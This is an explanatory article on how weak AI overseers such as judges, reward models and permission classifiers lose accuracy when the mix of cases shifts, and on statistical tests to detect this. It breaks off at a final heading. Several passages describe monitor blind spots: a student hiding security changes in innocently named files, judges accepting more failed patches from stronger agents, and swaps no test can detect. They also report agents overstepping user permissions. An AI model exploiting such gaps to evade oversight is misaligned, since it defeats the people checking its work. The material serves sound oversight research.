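# Detecting and correcting a change in the mix of situations a weak AI overseer is asked to judge

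## An overseer calibrated on one mix of situations and asked to judge another

In AI safety, an overseer is a judge whose verdicts are used to train another model or to monitor it while it works. The overseer can be a person, a small language model, a reward model (a network that scores answers for training) or a general-purpose model instructed to grade. The model being judged, called the student, is often more capable than the overseer.

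In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) expect that humans will usually be unable to judge the work of future models reliably. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, for example, human reviewers will not be able to say reliably whether the code is safe to run or does what the user wanted. In their own experiments, small models supervise GPT-4. Fatigue is another reason to replace human reviewers with AI. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, so Anthropic built a classifier, running on its Sonnet 4.6 model, that rules on the riskier actions in the user's place.

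A weak overseer is still useful if somebody knows how often it errs. To find out, developers collect a calibration set of cases with known right answers, train the overseer on some of them and measure its error rates on others. The overseer then judges the supervised queries, which nobody has labelled. If these queries come from a different mix of situations, the measured error rates no longer apply. Label-shift estimators, statistical methods that infer a changed mix from unlabelled data, offer a way to detect the change and correct for it. Whether they can do so for a weak overseer depends a great deal on what else has changed along with the mix.

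### What one accuracy figure hides

Take an overseer that reviews code changes of two situation types. Type A is routine edits, such as renaming a variable. Type B is security-sensitive changes, such as a new way of checking passwords. The calibration set is 80% A and 20% B, and the overseer gives the right verdict on 95% of A and 70% of B. Its overall accuracy is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90.

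Now suppose that half of the new queries are type B:

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.825.

The overseer's accuracy on each type hasn't changed, but it now makes 175 mistakes in a thousand cases, up from 100, and 150 of them are on security-sensitive changes, up from 60. A different overseer, right on 90% of A and 90% of B, would have stayed at 90% on the new mix, but overall accuracy on the calibration set can't distinguish the two overseers because both would score 90%.

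Gaps of this size between types are common. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the top reward model scores 98.4 on telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones and 66.3 on precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u". Its average is 84.1 when the six domains count equally and about 88.7 when they are weighted by their number of test prompts, and each average is correct for its own mix.

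Language-model judges of coding agents also do better on some kinds of behavior than others. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared such judges with human annotators on 200 agent runs. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators about file reading, damage to the agent's environment and resource exhaustion. They did worse at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action in a long log.

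Security review is hard even for the best models. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight frontier models 265 real code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. These rates are not directly comparable to the 70% in the example, because the benchmark scores only flawed changes and requires a correct explanation of the cause. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but blamed a different mechanism, which would have looked like a success if the model had only answered "reject". Still, 70% on type B is not a pessimistic assumption. Human reviewers also seem to treat security-related changes differently. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that security-related changes by AI agents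 on GitHub receive 2.5 review comments on average, more than twice as many as the agents' other changes, and that reviewers merge a smaller share of them.

Anthropic's classifier shows how the choice of calibration cases can make an overseer look more reliable than it is. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user allowed. With only 52 cases, the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, but even 9% is higher than the synthetic figure. A team that had calibrated mostly on synthetic leaks, which are easy to produce in bulk, would have expected the classifier to miss far fewer overeager actions than it did.

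### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians call the labelled data the source and the unlabelled data the target. Here the calibration set is the source and the supervised queries are the target. Below, *x* is a case, *y* is its label, *p* denotes probabilities in the source and *q* denotes probabilities in the target.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) opens with the example of a clinic. In August, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and a model that reads chest X-rays flags about that share. In January it flags 5%. Nobody can tell what the true rate is now, or whether the model is still accurate, without some assumption about what stayed the same. The named shifts, such as label shift, are assumptions of this kind.

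**Label shift** means that class frequencies change while the distribution of cases within each class stays the same, so *q(y)* differs from *p(y)* but *q(x|y)* = *p(x|y)*. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) give the example of a bank that sorts customer messages, one in ten of which is a complaint. After an outage, four in ten are complaints, but the complaints read the same as before. In oversight, label shift can occur when a software team starts to replace its login system. The share of security-sensitive edits rises, while edits of each type look the same as before.

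**Covariate shift** occurs when the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of correct answers for each input does not, so *q(x)* differs from *p(x)* while *q(y|x)* = *p(y|x)*. For example, a student might begin to write longer code changes. The correct verdict on any given code change stays the same, but the overseer now sees more long ones and may judge them less accurately.

These two assumptions lead to different corrections. Lipton and colleagues consider a case where the only recorded symptom is a cough. Under label shift, a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic, because a larger share of the people coughing have it. Under covariate shift, the chance of pneumonia given a cough does not change by definition, so a clinic that assumed covariate shift would underestimate the epidemic.

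**Concept shift** is a looser term, used here for any change within a situation type, whether in how its cases look, what the right verdict is, or how often the overseer errs. A student that moves its security-relevant changes into files with innocent-sounding names alters how type B looks. A company that bans an old encryption library alters the right verdict, because edits that use the library are no longer acceptable.

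The overseer's own error rate can also change, most obviously when the overseer is human. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one permission prompt had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the classifier. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, a decline that counting dangerous commands would not reveal.

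A frozen model's error rate can change when the student it judges changes. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, ran fixed judges over patches from 35 public coding-agent submissions. The judges' errors depended on which agent had written the patch, even among patches for the same task with the same test outcome. The judges accepted a larger share of failed patches from more capable agents, and in a follow-up on eight configurations of another agent, the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance averaged 0.94. This is a problem for weak oversight, where the student is meant to keep improving.

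Unlabelled queries alone cannot show which of these shifts has happened. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a version of this for judges that report probabilities. If nothing restricts how right answers relate to inputs, there are two possible targets that look identical in unlabelled data, and every correction procedure leaves an average gap of at least 25 percentage points between stated probability and actual frequency in one of them. A companion paper, *CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026), uses one penalty for shifts in inputs within a group and another for changes in the right answers for a given input. Without further assumptions, unlabelled queries cannot bound either penalty.

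### What plays the part of the label

In oversight, the "label" in "label shift" could naturally be either the situation type or the correct verdict, and the two choices call for different assumptions.

When the label is the situation type, as in the running example, a developer wants the new shares of A and B in order to recompute the overseer's accuracy or reweight its verdicts. This assumes that the joint distribution of inputs and correct verdicts stays the same within each type: *q(x,v|t)* = *p(x,v|t)*, where *v* is the correct verdict and *t* the type. Estimating the new mix requires only the part about inputs. Applying the 95% and 70% accuracies to the queries also requires the part about verdicts. After the ban on the encryption library, the estimated mix could be right and the 70% badly wrong. The overseer itself must also stay the same, which is true of a model with fixed weights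 and a fixed prompt but not of a reviewer who gets tired.

Alternatively, the label is the verdict, acceptable or not, and the aim is to estimate how much of the student's work is acceptable. Full label shift would require the acceptable cases and the unacceptable cases each to look as they did before. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assume only that the judge's two error rates stay fixed, meaning how often it rejects good answers and how often it accepts bad ones. They make this assumption because the same model judges the calibration and test data with the same prompt. The share of good answers differs between the two sets because people label calibration data in advance, while test data arrive later in batches.

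A change in the mix of types can break this assumption. Suppose the same fraction of edits is unacceptable in both types, and the overseer errs equally often on good and bad edits of a given type. On the calibration mix it then catches 90% of unacceptable edits. At half and half it catches 82.5%, because more of the unacceptable edits are of the type it handles badly. An error rate that the verdict reading treats as constant has changed, even though the overseer has not. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a similar effect using Youden's index, which is the share of good answers accepted plus the share of bad answers rejected, minus one. A coin toss scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. When judging answers from the model Qwen 2.5, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.52 on mathematics and 0.38 on biology. On answers from Gemma 3, it scored 0.40 on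 mathematics and 0.09 on biology, the latter statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

The verdict reading fits some changes better. If a student becomes careless and makes more mistakes of the same kinds, in the same proportions across types, the main change is a larger share of unacceptable work. In terms of types, this is a concept shift, because the balance of good and bad edits has changed within both A and B.

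Lipton and colleagues pass on the rule of thumb that label shift suits problems where the label causes the input, as disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift suits those where the input determines the label. Types of edit look like causes, since a task to rebuild the login system leads to a security-sensitive edit. Whether an edit is acceptable, however, depends mostly on its contents. So when only the mix of types changes, and the correct verdict depends on the edit alone, the same change is label shift in the types and covariate shift in the verdicts.

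### When the type is itself a guess

When a rule identifies each query's type without error, the new mix can be found by counting the queries of each type, with no estimation. For example, Claude Code treats file edits inside the project folder differently from shell commands, and a log records which is which.

It is harder to tell whether an edit is security-sensitive. One of the flaws in Yang and colleagues' benchmark depended on code that the reviewed change did not touch. So the developer needs a tagger, a classifier that predicts each case's type, and the tagger makes mistakes. In the running example, it labels 10% of type A cases and 80% of type B cases as "B".

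| | Type A: routine edits | Type B: security-sensitive changes | Whole calibration set | New queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the calibration set | 80% | 20% | 100% | – |
| Overseer gives the right verdict | 95% | 70% | 90% | unknown (82.5% if half are B) |
| Tagger says "B" | 10% | 80% | 24% | 45% |

What connects tags to types is the mixing identity. The rate of each tag among the queries equals the sum, over types, of the tag rate within the type times the share of the type:

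*q*(tag) = Σ *p*(tag | type) × *q*(type).

The tag rates on the right come from the calibration set and can be reused under label shift. A fixed tagger's output depends only on the case, so if type B edits look the same as before, it will still tag 80% of them "B". Every type among the queries must also occur in the calibration set, because otherwise its tag rate has not been measured. On the calibration set, the identity gives 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.24, which matches the table.

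Counting tags would already give the wrong share of B there. The tagger marks 24% of the cases "B" though only 20% are B, and a third of the tagged cases are routine edits. With these error rates, the count overstates the share of B when the true share is below one third and understates it when the true share is above. Lee and colleagues derive the same pattern for verdicts, where the overseer itself does the tagging. A judge that accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above.

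Among the new queries the tagger says "B" 45% of the time. If *b* is the unknown share of type B, then

0.45 = (1 − *b*) × 0.10 + *b* × 0.80.

If the 10% and the 80% still hold, the true share of security-sensitive changes must be higher than the tagged share, because 45% is above one third. Solving for *b* is the simplest case of inverting a confusion matrix, the table of how often a classifier gives each answer for each true class.

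## What a changed mix does to a strong model trained on weak supervision

Suppose the developer in the running example uses the overseer's verdicts as training labels for the student. A student that copied the overseer exactly would learn all of its mistakes, 175 in every thousand of the half-and-half queries. Students are often more accurate than the labels they train on, but a change in the mix can reduce that advantage.

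### Training on a weaker model's labels

Burns and colleagues introduced the method, which they call weak-to-strong learning. A small model, the overseer, learns a task from correct labels and then labels new cases. A larger pretrained model, the student, trains on these labels, including the mistaken ones. To see how well the larger model could have done, the researchers also train a copy of it on correct labels. The *performance gap recovered* is the student's lead over the overseer divided by the copy's lead over the overseer. It is 1 if the student matches the copy, 0 if it matches the overseer, and negative if it does worse than the overseer.

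When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for reward modelling, the task closest to oversight. Burns and colleagues suggest that the method works because the larger model already learned much about the task in pretraining, so the labels only need to bring that knowledge out. The mix never changed in these experiments, because the overseer and the student saw cases from the same distribution.

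### A theory of mismatched mixes

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyze how a changed mix affects a strong model trained on a weak overseer's labels. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in most of the data but has no bearing on the right answer. For example, most photographs of cows show a pasture, and most of camels show a desert. These typical photographs form a majority group, and the others, such as a cow in a desert, form a minority group. The overseer learns from a calibration set with minority share η_ℓ, then labels queries with minority share η_u. The strong model, or student, trains on those labels, and both models are tested on data with minority share η_t.

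In this theory, only the mix changes. The right answer to a case is a number, calculated as a weighted sum of "core features" (the animal) plus some noise. "Group features" (the background) indicate which group a case belongs to. Both models can express the right answer exactly, but their representations also contain products of core and group features, which are irrelevant to the right answer. The student counts as stronger because it has no more group features than the overseer, and usually fewer, so it needs less data to learn the task.

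| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| η_ℓ, η_u, η_t | minority share in the calibration set, the queries and the test set |
| γ_z, ν_z | number of core features divided by the number of calibration cases, and by the number of queries |
| σ_y² | variance of the noise in the calibration labels |
| p_T, p_S | one plus the number of group features in the overseer (T for "teacher") and in the student; p_T is at least 2 |
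| μ_T, μ_S | difference between the minority's average and the majority's, in the overseer's and the student's group features |
| σ_ξ² | variance of each group feature within a group |
| Ξ | overlap between the two models' group features; zero if they have none in common |
| ‖ ‖² | sum of squared entries |

Error here means average squared error, leaving out the noise that no model could predict. If the numbers of core features, calibration cases and queries all grow in proportion, the errors approach

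overseer's error = σ_y² γ_z [ p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)² ‖μ_T‖² / σ_ξ² ]

student's error = σ_y² γ_z [ 1 + ‖Ξ‖² + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ) μ_T + (η_t − η_u) Ξμ_S‖² / σ_ξ² + R ]

where R = ν_z (p_T − 1 − ‖Ξ‖²) [ p_S + (η_t − η_u)² ‖μ_S‖² / σ_ξ² ]. This last term becomes negligible when queries are plentiful.

The overseer's formula works much like the error of a fitted straight line, which is smallest in the middle of the data and grows toward the ends. The products of core and group features should get coefficients of zero, but noisy labels make the coefficients slightly wrong. These errors do the least harm when the test set has the same average background as the calibration set. A different minority share shifts that average, and the harm grows with the square of the shift.

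Now take a student that has no group features in common with its overseer, so Ξ = 0. It can't reproduce the way the overseer's mistakes vary with the background, so it learns their average over the queries. This averaging removes a lot of noise, and the first term falls from p_T to 1. But the average is taken at the queries' mix, which is (η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T away from the mix that the overseer knows best. The student keeps the resulting error on every test set. Writing *s* for ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ², the squared separation of the groups relative to the noise, and assuming plentiful queries, the student's gain over its overseer is

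gain = σ_y² γ_z [ (p_T − 1) + (η_t − η_ℓ)² *s* − (η_u − η_ℓ)² *s* ].

If the queries have the same mix as the calibration set, the last term is zero and the student always outperforms the overseer. Otherwise the gain shrinks with the square of the difference in minority shares. When the two models do have group features in common, the student copies more of the overseer's noise, and the best minority share for the queries can differ from η_ℓ.

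In the running example, η_ℓ = 0.2 and η_u = 0.5. In units of σ_y²γ_z, the formula gives an overseer error of p_T + 0.04*s* on routine edits and p_T + 0.64*s* on security-sensitive changes. Like the overseer in the example, the modeled overseer does worse on the type it saw less of. The student's error is 1 + 0.09*s* on both types. The student therefore does better than its overseer on security-sensitive changes, but it can do worse on routine edits if the two types are far enough apart.

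### The case where the student loses

Liu and colleagues also give a case in which the student does worse than its overseer overall. The calibration set is 40% minority, the queries are 10% minority and the test set is balanced. The overseer's penalty is then (0.5 − 0.4)²*s* = 0.01*s* and the student's is (0.1 − 0.4)²*s* = 0.09*s*. The gain is proportional to

(p_T − 1) + 0.01*s* − 0.09*s* = (p_T − 1) − 0.08*s*,

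which is negative when *s* exceeds (p_T − 1)/0.08 = 12.5(p_T − 1). With a single group feature, p_T = 2, the group averages would have to be about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Having fewer queries only adds to the student's error, so the student loses above this threshold however many queries there are.

Taking this threshold literally would be a mistake, though. The error on a balanced test set must equal the average of the errors on the two groups. The formula gives the overseer a penalty in this case of 0.16*s* on the majority (η_t = 0) and 0.36*s* on the minority (η_t = 1), which average to 0.26*s*, but it gives 0.01*s* for the balanced set.

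The discrepancy comes from a step in the proof that uses η²μ_Tμ_Tᵀ, where a group label of 0 or 1 would give ημ_Tμ_Tᵀ. In effect, the proof shifts every case by the same amount when the mix changes and omits the spread between the groups. With that spread included, a student with plentiful queries and Ξ = 0 keeps its lead at these shares, however far apart the groups are. If the student's features also contain no information about the group, the squared difference in shares still adds to its error, but the added error levels off as the groups move apart. Liu and colleagues' simulations match the published formulas, as they would if the simulations also shifted every case by the same amount.

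### Balancing the queries can make the student worse

In experiments that don't depend on the formulas, Liu and colleagues formed ten overseer–student pairs from five pretrained image models and trained only the final classification layer of each model. They used four datasets, each with a built-in spurious correlation. The calibration set was either balanced or had the dataset's original minority share. They varied the minority share of the queries but kept the number of queries fixed. The test sets were balanced.

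| Dataset | Spurious correlation | Original minority share | Balanced calibration set: pairs whose gain rose with more minority queries | Imbalanced calibration set: pairs whose gain fell when the queries became balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird type and background | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | age and gender of faces | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | cat or dog, indoors or outdoors | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
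| ImageNet-9 | object and background | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The last column is surprising because balancing the data is a standard remedy for spurious correlations. The overseer and the test set stayed the same while the queries changed, so a smaller gain means that the student became less accurate, even though balancing brought the queries closer to the mix of the test set.

This is likely because the overseer labels the extra minority cases badly. In the running example, more security-sensitive changes among the queries likewise mean more wrong labels. An overseer with a balanced calibration set labels minority cases better, so adding more of them helps the strong model. A developer could also correct for the difference in mix on the calibration side, by giving the rarer calibration cases more weight when training the overseer (importance-weighted training).

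In three of the datasets only the mix changed, although it changed in more than one respect. In Waterbirds, waterbirds make up 23% of the imbalanced pool and half of the balanced pool, so the share of each bird type probably changed along with the share of unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-9 is a harder case because its imbalanced set has no minority cases, so balancing the queries gives the overseer a type of case it has never seen. No importance weight exists for that type, because its share of the calibration set is zero.

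### Retraining on the confident cases

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which group each case belongs to. After the usual training, they select the queries on which the student is most confident and train it again on those, still with the overseer's labels. They also replace the usual loss, −log *c*, with (1 − *c*ᵏ)/*k*, where *c* is the probability that the student gives to the overseer's label and *k* is between 0 and 1. The usual loss grows without limit as the student becomes more confident that a label is wrong. With *k* = 0.7, the new loss can't exceed about 1.4, so a wrong label from the overseer affects the student less.

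The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, some with a balanced overseer and imbalanced queries and others with the reverse. The mean relative improvement was 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 21.1% on Waterbirds, 3.8% on BFFHQ and 7.7% on BG-COCO. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group.

All three failures occurred with an imbalanced overseer and balanced queries, and all three pairs included the image model MAE. Accuracy fell by 1.4% for CLIP and MAE on BFFHQ, by 3.5% for DINOv2 and MAE on BG-COCO, and by 3.1% for ConvNeXt and MAE on BG-COCO.

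In the setting where these failures occurred, selecting the confident cases matters more than changing the loss. Training on all the queries instead lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the dataset, while using the usual loss lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0. The confident cases come almost entirely from the majority group, and the overseer labelled nearly all of them correctly. Selecting them therefore moves the mix of queries back toward the mix the overseer was trained on.

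For a code-review overseer this is a slight concern, since the retraining set would probably consist mostly of routine edits. On the image benchmarks, accuracy on the worst group still rose on average in this setting, by 32% on Waterbirds and by just under 4% on BFFHQ and BG-COCO. But the experiments took any validation data they needed from the balanced, labelled test pool. A developer with only unlabelled queries would have to choose the fraction of cases and the value of *k* some other way.

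### Learning which overseer to trust

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which an overseer trained on ordinary photographs labeled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and frost. On 11 of the 19, the student was less accurate than its overseer. Corruption changes how the images within each class look. A blurred dog is still a dog, but it looks different from the dogs in the calibration set. The results are therefore little evidence of what a change in the mix alone would do.

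The RAVEN method uses several overseers and learns how much to trust each one. The label for a case is a weighted average of the overseers' predictions. Training alternates between adjusting the student to fit the averaged labels and adjusting the weights so that the labels fit the student. On its own, this procedure could favor whichever overseer happens to resemble the untrained student, so the student first trains with equal weights, using only the cases on which all the overseers agree.

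On three image datasets, with three overseers, RAVEN recovered 16.1% of the performance gap on average. Weighting the overseers equally recovered 10.4%, and ordinary training with a single overseer recovered 1.8%. Jeon and colleagues describe this as a 55% improvement over the best alternative, based on the ratio of 16.1 to 10.4, but most of the gap remains.

RAVEN did better on a preference task in which overseers trained to judge helpfulness had to judge harmlessness. It recovered 59% of the gap, compared with 41% for equal weights. More than the mix changed in these tests, too. The image datasets involved new camera locations, hospitals and dates, and one text task went from Indian to American medical exam questions. Another test, on Amazon reviews, combined new reviewers with a change in the mix.

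RAVEN usually gives the most weight to the most accurate overseer, without using any correct labels for the new cases. But it measures agreement with the student, which has learned from the overseers. Jeon and colleagues' explanation of why this works assumes that the overseers' combined prediction is usually close to that of the best one. That assumption could fail for three code reviewers trained on the same calibration set with few security-sensitive changes, because they might all miss the same flaws. RAVEN also gives each overseer one weight for all cases, so it can't give more weight to one reviewer on routine edits and to another on security. Jeon and colleagues tried separate weights for each case, but these worked less well, which they attribute to difficulties in optimization.

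### Reward models that meet a different set of preferences

The shift can also come after training. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used three datasets of human or AI preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others in the same category. They trained the overseer, a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on half of each training set, and it then labelled the other half for a student with 8 billion. In the notation above, η_u equals η_ℓ and only the test set differs. Liu and colleagues' theory predicts that this arrangement will favor the student.

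Students given ordinary weak-to-strong training still beat their overseer in 22 of 24 tests on an unfamiliar dataset, tied in one and lost the other by 0.04 points. But a student can beat its overseer and still be inaccurate. A Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 picked the preferred answer 75.7% of the time on that dataset's test set, but 54.4% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where its overseer scored 53.0% and guessing would score 50%.

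Weak labels explain only a small part of the students' lower accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. On average, the students were 6.37 points less accurate than a large model trained on correct labels from the dataset being tested. Le and colleagues found that 5.22 of those points would remain if each student had trained on correct labels from its original dataset, so the weak labels account for the other 1.15.

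Le and colleagues' remedy, ANCHOR, penalizes the student when its internal representations drift too far from those of the original pretrained model. This cut the part due to weak labels to 0.23 points and left the total at 5.45. It didn't help everywhere; on Anthropic's helpfulness data, a Qwen student trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points less accurate than its own overseer.

These datasets differ in much more than their mix of prompts. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, and preferred answers average 389 and 56 tokens respectively. The rules for choosing the better answer also differ. For Anthropic's data, people compared two answers, while for another dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated answers on several criteria. Le and colleagues call this a compound shift and don't try to separate its parts. Knowing the new share of each kind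 of prompt would not be enough to correct for it, because the preferred answer to the same prompt may have changed too.

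## Testing whether the mix has changed

In the running example, the tagger marks 24% of the calibration set and 45% of the new queries as "B". Over thousands of cases, chance doesn't explain a jump that large. It might explain a rise from 24% to 27%, because two samples from the same mix rarely give exactly the same rate. A statistical test measures how surprising a difference would be if the mix had stayed the same.

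### The black-box test

Lipton and colleagues call their test black-box shift detection, because it needs only a classifier's outputs and no access to its workings. It has three steps:

1. Run a fixed classifier, here the tagger, on calibration cases that played no part in its training. On its training cases it would probably make fewer mistakes, so its tags there could differ from its tags on new cases even with no shift.
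2. Run the same classifier on the new queries.
3. Compare the two sets of outputs with a two-sample test. The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. If it is below a chosen level, usually 5%, raise an alarm.

To see why this works, apply the mixing identity to both sets. Under label shift the tag rates within each type are the same in both, so subtracting one identity from the other gives

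*q*(tag) − *p*(tag) = Σ *p*(tag | type) × [*q*(type) − *p*(type)].

With two types, whatever share B gains, A loses, and this becomes

change in "B" tag rate = (0.80 − 0.10) × change in the share of B.

The tag rate can therefore stay at 24% only if the share of B stays at 20%. With more types, if the confusion matrix is invertible, different mixes always produce different tag rates, so unchanged tag rates again imply an unchanged mix.

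Lipton and colleagues tried the test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They made training, validation and test sets of 20,000 images each and removed a fraction of the fives from the first two. They trained a small neural network on the training set and compared its outputs on the validation and test sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With no fives removed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a test at the 5% level gave a false alarm 5% of the time. With half of the fives removed, the test detected the change more often than a kernel test, which compares the raw images through a similarity function. It did almost as well as an ideal test that used the true labels. Training the network for longer also helped.

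These conditions were favorable because Lipton and colleagues built the shift so that only the mix changed, and because handwritten digits are easy to tell apart. Types of code edit probably overlap more than digits do.

### How many cases the test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when there really is a change. To compare two tag rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 5% level with 80% power, each sample needs about

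*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

cases, where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For a rise from 24% to 27%, this is 7.85 × (0.1824 + 0.1971) / 0.0009, or about 3,300.

| "B" tag rate among the queries | Share of type B | Overseer's accuracy | Cases needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 24.3% | 88.9% | 3,300 |
| 31% | 30% | 87.5% | 630 |
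| 45% | 50% | 82.5% | 80 |

The changes that do the most damage are also the easiest to detect. The small rise to 27% lowers the overseer's accuracy by only about one point, and with 500 cases in each sample the test would miss it about four times in five. The tagger's mistakes make the rise harder to detect. If the developer could count the types directly, about 1,500 cases would be enough. However, the formula assumes independent cases, and fifty edits from one login project carry less information than fifty unrelated edits.

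Extra queries can't fully make up for a small calibration set. With 1,000 calibration cases, the test would detect the rise to 27% only about 60% of the time even with unlimited queries, because they would show exactly how the new cases are distributed but add no information about the old ones. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) proves a general limit of this kind for tests that assume nothing about the shape of the distributions. Since the comparison uses tags and not labels, a developer who kept unlabelled cases from the same source as the calibration set can tag those too, to enlarge the old sample.

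Large changes in the mix show up quickly when language models act as judges. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that pick from a fixed list of options, a design that some developers use for cheap first-stage judges. After 200 ordinary items, the researchers switched to news stories with very uneven topic frequencies. They ran a chi-squared test, which compares counts per category, on the predicted labels in a 50-item window. The test detected the switch in 95% of streams for a small model and 99% for a larger one, after about 36 items on average. Detectors that tracked the model's confidence or its internal representation of the input detected the switch in only 0–1% of streams, because each story still looked ordinary and the model stayed just as confident. The chi-squared test also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, against a target of 5%.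 Saeed and colleagues take this as a sign that their simulated alarm thresholds were somewhat optimistic.

### Swaps that leave no trace

The test can detect a change in the mix only if the tagger marks the affected types at different rates. Suppose type B consists of login changes and encryption changes, each 10% of the calibration set. The tagger marks 80% of both as "B", but the overseer is right on 90% of login changes and 50% of encryption changes, which averages to the same 70% as before. If encryption changes replace all the login changes, the overseer's overall accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The tag rate stays at 24%, so the test would miss the swap no matter how many queries it used.

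In the confusion matrix, the columns for login and encryption changes are identical, so the matrix has no inverse. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes, which lets the test work for the remaining types but still doesn't detect the swap. They also suggest using the tagger's probabilities instead of its hard labels, which helps if it gives, say, 0.9 to most login changes and 0.7 to most encryption changes.

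A developer who monitors only the overseer's verdicts, without the tagger, can miss even a complete change in the mix. Suppose half the edits of each type are acceptable, and the overseer errs equally often on good and bad edits. It then accepts 50% of type A and 50% of type B, so the mix could move entirely from A to B without changing the acceptance rate.

### Which detectors work for which shifts

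Early evidence favored testing a classifier's outputs for almost every kind of shift. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared detectors on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The shifts included noise, rotation, adversarial edits and the removal of images from one class. Testing the classifier's probabilities worked best overall, detecting 70% of shifts with 1,000 new images and 79% with 10,000. At those sample sizes, a chi-squared test on the classifier's hard labels detected 46% and 57%, and tests on the raw pixels detected 54% and 72%.

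But most of those shifts altered the images. When the only change was that some or all of one class was removed, the best method's detection rate was 40% with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. Some of these changes were tiny. Removing a tenth of one class out of ten lowers its share from 10% to about 9%, and by the formula above, detecting this would take about 16,000 images in each sample even with a perfect classifier.

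A later benchmark on medical images found that no single detector suits every shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared tests on a diagnostic model's outputs with tests on general image features. The output test was best at detecting changes in how common a disease was, but on chest X-rays it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. Feature tests detected most of those changes but, on average, fewer than half of the changes in disease frequency. Running both tests, with a correction for using more than one, detected over 80% of nearly every kind of shift with 1,000 images. False alarms stayed near 5% except on one mammography dataset, where they were somewhat more frequent.

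A change in the proportion of women is a change in the mix of types. A pneumonia model presumably misses it because the task doesn't call for different outputs for men and women, much as the tagger above gives login and encryption changes the same tags. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, found the same weakness using 130,486 retinal images. Their model for diabetic eye disease caught between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity, so a changed mix of patients could do real harm. A test on the model's outputs detected changes in the share of patients with other illnesses but not in the share of each sex. Only a separate classifier, trained to tell old images from new ones, detected the change in the share of each sex, and it needed 30,000 training images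 to do so 79% of the time. Outlier detectors don't help with such shifts because no single image looks unusual.

For a code-review overseer, these results suggest using a tagger trained on the types where the overseer's accuracy differs most. A test on general features can serve as a backup for types that nobody thought to name.

### Testing again and again

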